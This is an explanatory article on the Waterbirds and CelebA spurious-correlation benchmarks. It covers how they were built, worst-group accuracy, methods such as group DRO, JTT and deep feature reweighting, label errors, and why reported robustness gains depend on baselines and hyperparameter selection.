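# Waterbirds and CelebA: why robustness gains on one benchmark often fail to transfer to others

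## How Waterbirds and CelebA are built and what they measure

Waterbirds and CelebA are labeled image datasets that researchers use to test image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. In Waterbirds, the classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. CelebA consists of celebrity portraits, and the usual task is to tell blond people from everyone else. Most of the waterbirds appear in front of water, and about 94% of the blond people in the training images are women, so a classifier can use the background or signs of gender in the face as cues. It then does badly on a mallard in a forest or a blond man.

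A link between a feature of the input and the label is a *spurious correlation* if it holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. The feature (here the background or the recorded gender) is called the *attribute*. Spurious correlations cause errors under *distribution shift*, which is any difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. Waterbirds and CelebA test one narrow type, *subpopulation shift*, in which the same kinds of image appear in different proportions, such as a larger share of waterbirds on land than in the training set.

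Since 2019, researchers have tested most new methods for resisting spurious correlations on Waterbirds and CelebA. Many of these methods raise accuracy on the rarest images by tens of percentage points, but much of that gain disappears on other data. This is partly due to the details of the two datasets, which differ from each other more than their frequent use together suggests.

### Birds cut out and pasted

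*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds to study classifiers that recognize an object by its background. The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a set of photographs of 200 species with a pixel-level mask outlining each bird. The backgrounds come from Places, a large collection of scene photographs.

Waterbirds has two classes. The "waterbirds" are seabirds (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin, tern) and waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot, Pacific loon), and all other species are "landbirds". Each bird was cut out of its photograph using a mask and pasted onto a new background of either water (an ocean or a natural lake) or land (a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on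 water and 5% are on land, and these proportions are reversed for the landbirds.

Sagawa and colleagues chose the strength of the correlation between bird type and background in Waterbirds rather than deriving it from where birds live. They released the scripts with the data so that others could swap in different backgrounds or change the proportions.

Each Waterbirds image has a label (waterbird or landbird) and an attribute (water or land). A *group* is the set of all images that share the same label and attribute value, so there are four groups. *Group labels* are annotations of each image's group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports 4,795 training images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

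The Waterbirds training set is imbalanced in two ways. By design, few birds appear on a mismatched background, and only 23% of the images show waterbirds. A waterbird on land therefore has a misleading background and also belongs to the rarer class. This matters because some methods may owe part of their success to correcting the class imbalance.

### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

The ordinary way to train a classifier is *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. It looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training images as small as possible:

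$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and $\ell$ is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. Every image has equal weight, so a group's weight is proportional to its size. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. Labeling every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird is correct for 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%), but wrong for every image in the two small groups.

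An average hides this. The usual remedy is to compute accuracy separately for each group and report the lowest figure, the *worst-group accuracy*:

$$\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}[f_\theta(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$, and the bracket equals 1 when the classifier $f_\theta$ gets image $i$ right and 0 otherwise.

The two measures can be far apart, as results from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) show. The researchers used ERM to train a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on Waterbirds. Their network was already pretrained on ImageNet, a large general-purpose photo collection. The table lists the accuracy they measured in each group and the group's size in the training set.

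| Group | Training images | Share of training set | ERM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |

To get the average, weight each accuracy by the group's count:

$$\frac{3498(0.993)+184(0.733)+1057(0.963)+56(0.726)}{4795}\approx 0.973$$

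The classifier's average accuracy is 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy is 72.6%. In a population with the training set's proportions, it would misclassify about 128 of 4,795 images, and only about 15 of those would be waterbirds on land. Even if it misclassified all 56 waterbirds on land, its average accuracy would still be above 96%.

The table also shows that the classifier errs about five times as often on waterbirds on water as on landbirds on land (3.7% against 0.7%), even though the background is helpful in both groups. Liu and colleagues suspect this is due to class imbalance, since the waterbird label is rare.

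ERM can fit every training example in the small groups and still fail on new images from those groups. When Sagawa and colleagues trained an ERM model to convergence with standard settings, it classified every training image correctly, including the waterbirds on land, but got only 60.0% of the waterbirds on land in the test set. A large network can memorize the 56 training images of waterbirds on land one by one while using the background to classify everything else.

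Sagawa and colleagues report the accuracy of the worst group rather than the mean of the four because they assume that future data will be some unknown mixture of the same groups. Accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so worst-group accuracy is a lower bound for every mixture (up to sampling error), reached when the mixture contains only the worst group. This bound holds only if the distribution of images within each group stays the same. It may fail if a waterbird appears in front of a parking lot, or if the waterbirds on land are suddenly all pelicans.

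### A hair-color task made from CelebA

The CelebA benchmark uses portraits from a 2015 dataset without pasting them onto new backgrounds. Each portrait comes with a list of yes-or-no traits, such as eyeglasses, smiling or wearing lipstick. Sagawa and colleagues used *Blond_Hair* as the label and *Male* as the attribute, which again gives four groups. They kept the dataset's official training, validation and test split. The counts below are from Jo and colleagues, and the accuracies are again those that Liu and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50 trained with ERM.

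| Group | Training | Validation | Test | ERM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not blond, female | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 | 95.1% |
| Not blond, male | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 | 99.3% |
| Blond, female | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 | 89.1% |
| Blond, male | 1,387 | 182 | 180 | 47.2% |

CelebA's training set has 162,770 images, 34 times as many as Waterbirds, and its smallest group is the 1,387 blond men. The ERM classifier is right 95.6% of the time on average, but slightly less than half the time on blond men.

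Gender predicts hair color in CelebA much less accurately than background predicts bird type in Waterbirds. In the Waterbirds training set, the background alone is enough for 95.0% accuracy. In CelebA, the rule "women are blond, men are not" is right for only 55% of the training images, because only 24.2% of the women are blond. Labeling everybody "not blond" would be right for 85%. Being male is still strong evidence against blond hair, since only 2.0% of the men are blond. When a man's hair is light or hard to make out, "not blond" is therefore nearly always the right guess. An ERM model presumably learns to guess this way, which leads it to misclassify blond men.

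On Waterbirds, accuracy drops about equally for the two groups whose background doesn't match the bird, whereas on CelebA it drops sharply for one group and stays near 90% or above for the other three. Liu and colleagues follow the usual convention of counting non-blond women as a "minority group" because they break the supposed link between women and blond hair, but non-blond women are the largest group in the training set, and ERM does well on them. A method could raise worst-group accuracy on CelebA by predicting "blond" more often, but that would help much less on Waterbirds, where the classifier errs in both directions.

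### Balanced and skewed held-out data

Training a model requires choosing *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate (how large a step to take at each update), how heavily to penalize large weights, and how long to train. In *model selection*, researchers normally train several models with different settings, score each one on a *validation set* of images not used in training, and keep the best. They then compute that model's final score on a separate test set.

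For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's official test set and set aside a random 20% of its training photographs for validation. In both held-out sets, they placed half of the landbirds on land backgrounds and half on water, and did the same for the waterbirds. A waterbird therefore has a 50% chance of appearing on land in validation and testing, compared with 5% in training. CelebA's held-out sets are as imbalanced as its training set, with blond men making up 0.85% of the training images, 0.92% of the validation images and 0.90% of the test images. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) used four datasets, of which only Waterbirds had a distribution shift between the training data and the held-out data.

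Sagawa and colleagues used an even split because the set was small. A fifth of the CUB training photographs is about 1,200 images, some 280 of them waterbirds. With the training set's 95/5 proportions, only about 14 of these waterbirds would have been on land, and each would have changed the worst-group score by seven points. The even split puts about 140 on land. They could choose the proportions because they were making the images themselves, but they had no way to produce more photographs of blond men for CelebA.

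They acknowledged that in a typical application the validation set would be a random slice of the available data, with all of its skew. They balanced theirs to compare training methods under stable hyperparameters, and they expected tuning for worst-group accuracy on a skewed set to be "more challenging and noisy". This seems a fair decision for that comparison, but it gives anyone who tunes on Waterbirds a validation set that already resembles the shifted test data. People with a real problem usually lack such a set, and later experiments on model selection have supported this concern.

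Two consequences for reading published scores follow from the splits.

The first is that the "average accuracy" in a Waterbirds results table usually describes a population with the same mix of groups as the training set. The test set is balanced by background, so the ERM model in the example would have a plain test accuracy far below 97.3%, at around 86% if the test set has roughly the same share of waterbirds as the training set. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight the group accuracies by the group sizes in the training set, as in the calculation above.

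Worst-group accuracy on CelebA is noisy because the worst group, blond men, has only 180 test images, so each image changes the result by more than half a percentage point. Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.7 points for their tuned ERM model (worst-group accuracy 47.8%) and 2.3 points for their best method (88.9%). The corresponding figures for Waterbirds are 1.9 and 1.1. These standard deviations reflect only the chance selection of test images, not variation between training runs. The gain from 47.8% to 88.9% is far larger than this noise, but a two-point lead over an earlier method on CelebA is weak evidence that the newer method is better.

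### How the pair became standard

Sagawa and colleagues reported results on three datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, which contains sentence pairs in which negation words such as "never" tend to appear with the label "contradiction". Two years later, Liu and colleagues reused all three in the same versions, including the Waterbirds splits, and added CivilComments, which contains online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with the label "toxic". They built on Sagawa and colleagues' released code and, for the strongest comparison method, copied the published scores on the three shared datasets instead of rerunning it.

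That made a suite of four datasets, two of images and two of text. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, described the four as popular benchmarks and called for a closer look at them. SubpopBench, a larger benchmark from 2023, includes both image datasets. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, built Citybirds, a clone of Waterbirds that uses urban and rural scenes instead of water and land. At the end of 2025, Hill and colleagues were still using the four datasets as "standard benchmarks" and fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on the two image datasets, as Sagawa and colleagues had done six years earlier.

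Researchers now also use Waterbirds to test models that aren't purely image classifiers. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses it to test Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which takes text as well as images. The prompt asks whether the picture shows a landbird or a waterbird and adds, "Ignore the background for your answer," an instruction that can't be given to an earlier model like ResNet-50, which only takes images.

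Waterbirds and CelebA are probably popular for mundane reasons. Waterbirds is small enough to train on with little compute. Both datasets have a group label for every image, which is expensive to obtain for most real data. New methods also need earlier results for comparison, and those results are on Waterbirds and CelebA. These reasons have little to do with whether the two datasets represent spurious correlations in general, a question that Sagawa and colleagues did not claim to have settled.

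### Wrong labels in Waterbirds

Three years after Waterbirds appeared, *MaskTune* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) reported two defects in the dataset. The researchers noticed that some images were wrong while testing a training method that hides the image regions a classifier depends on most.

Some of the Places photographs used as backgrounds in Waterbirds already contained birds, so an image labeled "landbird" might show a landbird in front and a waterbird behind. Taghanaki and colleagues removed such images by hand. Some landbirds were also labeled "waterbird", which the researchers attribute to similar species names without going into detail.

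Jo and colleagues identify the species as the Western Wood-Pewee, the Eastern Towhee and the Western Meadowlark. All three are songbirds that neither look nor live like waterbirds. But "Western" and "Eastern" both end in "tern", and the tern is on the list of seabirds that Sagawa and colleagues used. The most likely cause is a text search for "tern" that also matched these three names. This is an inference from the names, but it fits the explanation that Taghanaki and colleagues gave.

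With 200 species and 4,795 training images, Waterbirds has about 24 training images per species on average. If the three landbird species mislabeled as waterbirds are about average, some 70 of the 1,113 training "waterbirds", or around 6%, are really landbirds. In the test set, half of the mislabeled birds appear on land backgrounds and count toward the group on which classifiers usually do worst. A classifier that correctly labels a meadowlark in a forest as a landbird is therefore marked wrong. But the same wrong label occurs in training, so a network can also learn to label meadowlarks as waterbirds, which would raise its measured accuracy on them. It is hard to tell which effect is larger without testing.

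Taghanaki and colleagues trained an ERM model on their corrected version and got a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, against the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported. The training set-ups also differed, and Liu and colleagues had reached 72.6% with ERM on the uncorrected data, so at least twelve of the twenty points could have come from something other than the corrected labels. Taghanaki and colleagues also reran group DRO, a method that trains against the loss of the worst group, and it scored 89.3%. Its lead over ERM was under nine points on the corrected data, compared with nearly 28 in the tuned comparison that Sagawa and colleagues ran on the original data. These results don't show how much of the decrease came from cleaner images and how much from a better-trained baseline, but in either case the size of the gap depends on more than the two methods.

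The corrected version has been public since 2022 but has not replaced the original. Hill and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Waterbirds has incorrect labels, but they use the uncorrected ones to keep their scores comparable with earlier work. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) sorts CUB species into land and water birds and still misclassifies the Eastern Towhee as a water bird, though its list may not derive from Waterbirds.

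The table of dataset statistics in Idrissi and colleagues mistakenly swaps the names of the two bird classes. It lists 3,498 waterbirds on water and only 56 landbirds on water, which would make waterbirds the more common class. The counts given above are correct.

### The gender label in CelebA

The main objection to CelebA is ethical. The dataset records gender in a single yes-or-no column named *Male*, and researchers read every "no" as "female". At best, this label describes how a face looks to someone. It is not evidence of how the person identifies, and the column has no option for people who are neither men nor women. When paper after paper treats the column as fact, the benchmark's users learn to think of gender as binary and visible in a face.

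One defense of the benchmark is that models in the hair-color task don't have to predict gender, and the gender label only sorts the test images to show whether a classifier works worse for some people than for others. Without such a label, the failure on blond men would not be visible in the 95.6% average. This defense is stronger when the label is used only for scoring than when a training method takes it as an input, as group DRO does.

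Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO on CelebA without the *Male* column, instead supplying *Wearing Lipstick* and four traits with no particular bearing on the problem, such as *Smiling* and *Oval Face*. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method had the *Male* column and 37.8% for ERM under the same strong regularization. A visible cue correlated with the gender label was enough for most of the improvement, which suggests that the benchmark's attribute should be described more modestly. In results on this dataset, "blond men" means portraits labeled "yes" for both *Blond_Hair* and *Male*.

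## The training methods and the gains their authors reported

To protect a rare group, a training method must identify its images. Group labels on the training set do this most directly, but they are expensive. The methods that most later papers use for comparison differ mainly in how many group labels they need and whether they use those labels to train the model or only for model selection.

### Group DRO

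*Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, replaces ERM's average loss with the loss of whichever group currently does worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta),\qquad L_g(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

Each $L_g$ is an average over a single group, so the 56 waterbirds on land matter as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land. Earlier researchers had used this objective for other kinds of shift. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to large pretrained networks. They also wrote a new algorithm for it, because an existing one that picked the worst group at every step was unstable in some of their tests.

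Their algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$, with the weights summing to 1, and makes two updates for every batch of images:

1. Compute the loss of each group and shift weight toward the groups where it is high:

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\exp(\eta L_g)}{\sum_{g'}q_{g'}\exp(\eta L_{g'})}$$

2. Change the model parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$.

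The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the weights move, and its default is 0.01. Suppose four groups start with equal weights, and three have a loss of 0.1 while the fourth has a loss of 2.1. One update raises the fourth group's weight by about 2% relative to the others. If the losses stayed the same for 100 updates, that group would have $e^2\approx 7.4$ times the weight of each other group, or 71% of the total. In practice, the extra weight lowers the group's loss, and the weights settle or shift toward other groups. This procedure adds less than 5% to the running time.

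Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, there is always a fixed weighting of the groups for which the group DRO solution is among the best solutions. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks. The researchers constructed an example with two data points in which group DRO reduces the worst loss to 0.6, while every fixed weighting leaves it at 1.0.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, but the trained model takes only the image as input. Sagawa and colleagues also used group labels on the validation set to choose hyperparameters and the stopping point.

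Their first results were mixed. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for ERM and group DRO under different amounts of *regularization*, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. They used an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights by adding $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ to the loss, and early stopping after one epoch (one pass through the training set).

| Setting | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
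|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularization | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One epoch | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Each method tuned | 63.7% | 91.4% | 47.8% | 88.9% |

With standard settings, group DRO was no better than ERM on CelebA. Both models had fitted nearly every training image, so no group had a high loss. Sagawa and colleagues say group DRO brings no improvement in this setting, which is true of CelebA but hard to reconcile with their own 17-point gain on Waterbirds.

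The researchers also tested strong regularization, raising the L2 penalty to 10,000 times its default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. Group DRO improved a great deal, but ERM got much worse, because a model that can't fit every example and minimizes the average loss sacrifices accuracy on the smallest group. The 79-point gap after one epoch on Waterbirds therefore mostly reflects a very bad ERM model. The last row is the most useful comparison because it gives each method the settings that produced its best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. There, group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 27.7 points higher than ERM's on Waterbirds and 41.1 points higher on CelebA, while its average accuracy is 3.5 and 2.0 points lower.

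Two details of that last row matter for anyone trying to reproduce it.

The tuned version of group DRO has an extra term. Accuracy on small groups tends to be lower on new images than on training images, so Sagawa and colleagues add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum. With $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the waterbirds on land and only 0.03 to that of the landbirds on land. The term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds under the strong L2 penalty, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Other runs of group DRO on Waterbirds without the term will probably score in the mid-eighties.

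Sagawa and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, which draws training images from each group with equal probability, using the same search over penalties and stopping points. It reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, achieving more than 85% of group DRO's gain over ERM on each dataset. Group DRO's advantage was clearest on the text dataset MultiNLI, where it scored 77.7%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 64.8% for equal sampling.

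### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice*, or JTT, does without group labels on the training set. Liu and colleagues started from the observation that a regularized ERM model tends to get the rare groups wrong even on its own training data. Its mistakes are therefore a rough guide to which images belong to those groups. The method has two stages:

1. Train a model with ERM for $T$ epochs and collect the *error set* $E$, all the training images that it misclassifies.
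2. Train a second model on the full training set, with the images in $E$ weighted up by a factor $\lambda_{\text{up}}$:

$$\min_\theta\ \Big(\lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{i\in E}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)\Big)$$

The code does this by including $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ copies of each image in $E$ in every epoch. A factor of 1 gives ordinary ERM. The length of the first stage matters because a model that trains for too long fits every training image and leaves the error set empty. Liu and colleagues chose a first stage of 60 epochs and a factor of 100 for Waterbirds, and one epoch and a factor of 50 for CelebA.

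They chose these values, along with the learning rate, L2 penalty and stopping point, by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. JTT uses group labels only for this model selection, but it loses most of its advantage when researchers tune it for average accuracy instead.

JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for ERM in the same paper. Its average accuracy was lower than ERM's, at 93.3% versus 97.3% on Waterbirds and 88.0% versus 95.6% on CelebA.

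Liu and colleagues then used the training set's group labels to look inside the error set. On Waterbirds it contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, or 49 of the 56, and these made up 19.1% of the set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. That puts the size of the error set at about 257 images. They also published how over- or underrepresented each group was, which is enough to work out roughly what the second model trains on:

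| Group | Share of training set | Images in error set | Share of error set | Share of second-stage data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | about 4 | 1–2% | 13% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | about 69 | 27% | 23% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | about 136 | 53% | 48% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | about 49 | 19% | 16% |

More than half of the images in the error set are waterbirds on water, presumably because of the class imbalance. Upweighting the error set raises the share of waterbirds in the data from 23% to about 64%, so JTT reverses that imbalance as well as weakening the link between bird and background.

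Both changes contribute to the score. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, losing six of the fourteen points JTT had gained over ERM. When they instead replaced every image in the set with a random one from the same group, accuracy stayed at 86%. JTT seems to work by changing the mix of groups, and it hardly matters which images it picks within each group.

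The class effect is even larger on CelebA. The error set includes 94.7% of the blond men, but they make up only 9.4% of the set, and blond women make up about three quarters. A factor of 50 raises the share of blond people in the training data from 15% to roughly 72%. A model trained on this data will tend to predict "blond", which lowers its accuracy on the much larger non-blond groups. This would explain why average accuracy dropped by more than seven points, though Liu and colleagues did not test it directly.

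They compared JTT with two other methods that need no group labels on the training set. *Learning from Failure* trains two networks side by side. The first uses a loss that favors easy examples, so that it learns the spurious correlation. The second weights each example by the first network's loss divided by the sum of both networks' losses. *CVaR DRO*, named after conditional value at risk in finance, minimizes the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training examples with the highest loss, reselecting those examples at every step.

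Liu and colleagues ran Learning from Failure and CVaR DRO themselves and tuned both with validation group labels, as they had for JTT. Learning from Failure reached 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA, and CVaR DRO reached 75.9% and 64.4%. They suspect that CVaR DRO loses accuracy because its selection of high-loss images changes during training. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of that selection, compared with 19% of JTT's fixed error set.

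### Deep feature reweighting

Group DRO and JTT both retrain the whole network, on the assumption that it learned the wrong things under ERM. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) questioned that assumption in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM and tested it on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain gray background. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the ordinary images and 93.7% on the gray ones. A network trained only on birds against gray did little better on the gray images, at 95.5%.

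They repeated the test with a training set in which every bird was on its matching background. Accuracy fell to 38.4% on ordinary images but was still 94% on images with a gray background. The network could evidently recognize the birds, and its errors came from how its last layer combined bird and background features.

*Deep feature reweighting*, or DFR, therefore replaces only the last layer:

1. Train a network on the training set with ERM. Everything before the last layer now turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, its *features*.
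2. Discard the last layer and keep the rest fixed.
3. Make a group-balanced set $B$ from held-out data by taking every image in the smallest group and an equal number of random images from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer to $B$ by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_{i\in B}\ell\big(w^\top\phi(x_i)+b,\ y_i\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

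Kirichenko and colleagues repeated steps 3 and 4 with ten random balanced sets and averaged the resulting weights. Their held-out data was the benchmark's validation set, so each balanced set had only 532 images for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA. For DFR, they tuned only the penalty strength, $\lambda$. They chose it on half of the validation set and then refitted the layer on all of it.

DFR scored 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, against 74.9% and 46.9% for the ERM networks it started from. Its scores are about level with those of tuned group DRO, and the only training it adds to the ERM networks is a logistic regression.

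DFR uses no group labels on training images, but it trains on validation images and their group labels, which group DRO and JTT use only to choose between models. This gives DFR a data advantage on Waterbirds, where the validation set has 133 waterbirds on land and the training set has only 56. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group-labeled data should use it to improve the model, not only for tuning. This is sensible advice for practitioners, but it means that differences between DFR and group DRO results partly reflect the different data they train on.

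A variant of DFR that takes its balanced set from the training images gives some idea of how much the held-out data helps. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the variant at 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA, about three and eight points below the original DFR. The number of rare images can't fully explain these losses, because the larger one is on CelebA, where the training set has far more blond men than the validation set. The network has probably fitted its training images so well that their features are a poor guide to those of new images.

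### The gains side by side

The next table lists the original results, each beside the ERM score from the same paper. The figures for Learning from Failure and CVaR DRO come from Liu and colleagues.

| Method | Training-set group labels | Validation-set group labels | Waterbirds, ERM → method | CelebA, ERM → method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | For training | For model selection | 63.7% → 91.4% | 47.8% → 88.9% |
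| JTT | None | For model selection | 72.6% → 86.7% | 47.2% → 81.1% |
| Learning from Failure | None | For model selection | 72.6% → 78.0% | 47.2% → 77.2% |
| CVaR DRO | None | For model selection | 72.6% → 75.9% | 47.2% → 64.4% |
| DFR | None | For training the last layer and model selection | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |

The three groups of researchers reported ERM scores within a point of each other on CelebA, but their scores on Waterbirds range from 63.7% to 74.9%, even though all of them fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50. The apparent size of a gain on Waterbirds therefore depends a good deal on which group's ERM score is the baseline. Group DRO's lead of 27.7 points would be 16.5 points with Kirichenko and colleagues' baseline.

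This affects the best-known claim about JTT, that it closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. The group DRO scores in that comparison are those of Sagawa and colleagues, who had used a larger batch size on Waterbirds and the extra term for small groups. On Waterbirds the calculation is

$$\frac{86.7-72.6}{91.4-72.6}=75\%$$

and with the older ERM score of 63.7% in both places it would be 83%. The 75% in the headline is an average over four datasets, and it hides a wide spread, from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments.

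The gains on MultiNLI are also much smaller. Group DRO gained 11.3 points over ERM, DFR 8.8 and JTT 4.7. On CivilComments, JTT gained 11.9 points and DFR 14.5, but Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels does about as well there as group DRO. The improvements of 30 or 40 points in the papers that introduced these methods all come from CelebA.

### Scores in papers from 2025 and 2026

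Researchers still publish new methods tested on Waterbirds and CelebA. Three recent examples show the scores they report and how they compare these with older scores.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, present SCER, which adds a penalty on the last layer to group DRO. SCER averages the features of each group. The difference between the averages for waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water is a "background" direction, and the difference between those for waterbirds and landbirds on the same background is a "bird" direction. The penalty rises as the last layer relies more on the background direction and falls as it relies more on the bird direction. SCER needs group labels on the training set.

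In *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) try to guess the attribute instead. Their method, D2CP, uses an image-generating model to split each picture into separate concepts and looks for the ones that a biased classifier relies on most. It turns these into substitute group labels for group DRO. Zhao and colleagues list D2CP as using no group labels, but they need those labels for the validation set because they pick the final model by its worst-group accuracy there.

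In a 2026 paper, Jo, Kim and colleagues introduced POTER, which compares each training image with a reference set of mostly rare-group images from the validation set. Images that resemble the reference set get more weight in a single round of ERM training. POTER uses group labels only on the validation set, but they help determine the training weights, so they are used for more than model selection.

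The table shows each new method's worst-group accuracy, along with the scores for ERM and group DRO from the same paper. The first row repeats the tuned results from 2019.

| Paper's method | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: group DRO | Waterbirds: new method | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: group DRO | CelebA: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO (2019) | 63.7% | 91.4% | – | 47.8% | 88.9% | – |
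| SCER (2025) | 69.1% | 78.6% | 91.2% | 62.6% | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| D2CP (2026) | 75.0% | 86.5% | 90.8% | 67.4% | 88.3% | 91.8% |
| POTER (2026) | 62.6% | 90.6% | 90.9% | 47.7% | 89.3% | 90.4% |

None of the three new methods beats group DRO's 2019 score on Waterbirds. On CelebA they are ahead by 1.5 to 2.9 points, but the sampling error of the 2019 score alone is 2.3 points. Zhao and colleagues list higher scores for CPT, a 2024 method that uses group labels, with 93.5% on Waterbirds and 92.0% on CelebA. Methods that use no group labels on the training set have improved more. D2CP and POTER reach about 91% on both datasets, compared with JTT's 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA.

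In the group DRO columns, scores range from 78.6% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, almost 13 points, but stay within one point on CelebA. Such tables can mislead because much of this variation comes from where researchers get their baseline figures.

Park and colleagues mark which of their results come from other papers. On Waterbirds and CelebA, they took the results for all six baselines, including four from SubpopBench, from three earlier papers, and only the SCER row comes from new training runs. SCER leads group DRO by 12.6 points on Waterbirds using the SubpopBench figure for group DRO, but would trail it by 0.2 points using the figure from the original group DRO paper. An appendix also compares SCER with an early-stopped version of group DRO, which Park and colleagues consider the method's most competitive form.

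Copying baseline results from the original papers saves a lot of computing, and the inventors of a method have usually tuned it more carefully than a rival would. Zhao and colleagues copied results wherever they could, giving fairness as their reason, and the baseline figures they mark as their own runs are all for two other datasets. But their 86.5% for group DRO on Waterbirds is not the tuned score from the original paper. The networks differ too, since the JTT scores in their table are those Liu and colleagues got with a ResNet-50, while D2CP builds on ViT-B/16, a more recent type of pretrained network.

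That difference may matter more than the debiasing method does. In a separate experiment that removes the parts of D2CP one by one, Zhao and colleagues report 67.4% on CelebA for what they call the ERM baseline, about 20 points above the usual ERM score with a ResNet-50. D2CP gains 24 points over their baseline, compared with about 44 over the usual 47%.

Jo and colleagues (2026) also appear to combine old and new figures. Several of their baseline scores match those that Kirichenko and colleagues printed in 2022, down to the error margins, which suggests copying. They also report two scores on unaltered Waterbirds data for one baseline, AFR, which refits the last layer with extra weight on images that the ERM model handles badly. AFR scores 90.4% in the main comparison and 88.3% in a later table on mislabeled training data, in the column with no added errors. POTER scores 90.9%, so its lead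 over AFR is either 0.5 or 2.6 points. The later table also includes KNN-RAD, which scores 91.0% on the same data. POTER ranks first in the main comparison among methods without training-set group labels, but that comparison omits KNN-RAD.

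## Experiments that change only how hyperparameters are chosen

JTT, Learning from Failure and D2CP do not use group labels in training, but their published scores come from models selected using group labels on the validation set. To measure how much this selection contributes, researchers can train the same candidate models and change only the metric used to choose among them.

Hyperparameter selection can make a reported gain larger than the one a user would get. A method that trains without group labels may still need them to choose hyperparameters, in which case it is little use to someone who has none. The validation set may resemble the test set more than any data the user could collect, as in Waterbirds, where half of the validation birds have a mismatched background. Researchers may also pick the best of many validation scores that differ mostly by chance, which inflates the winning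 score, especially for methods with many settings to try.

The test score is still a valid estimate for the model the researchers picked, because none of this leaks test labels. But somebody with ordinary data might not have picked the same model.

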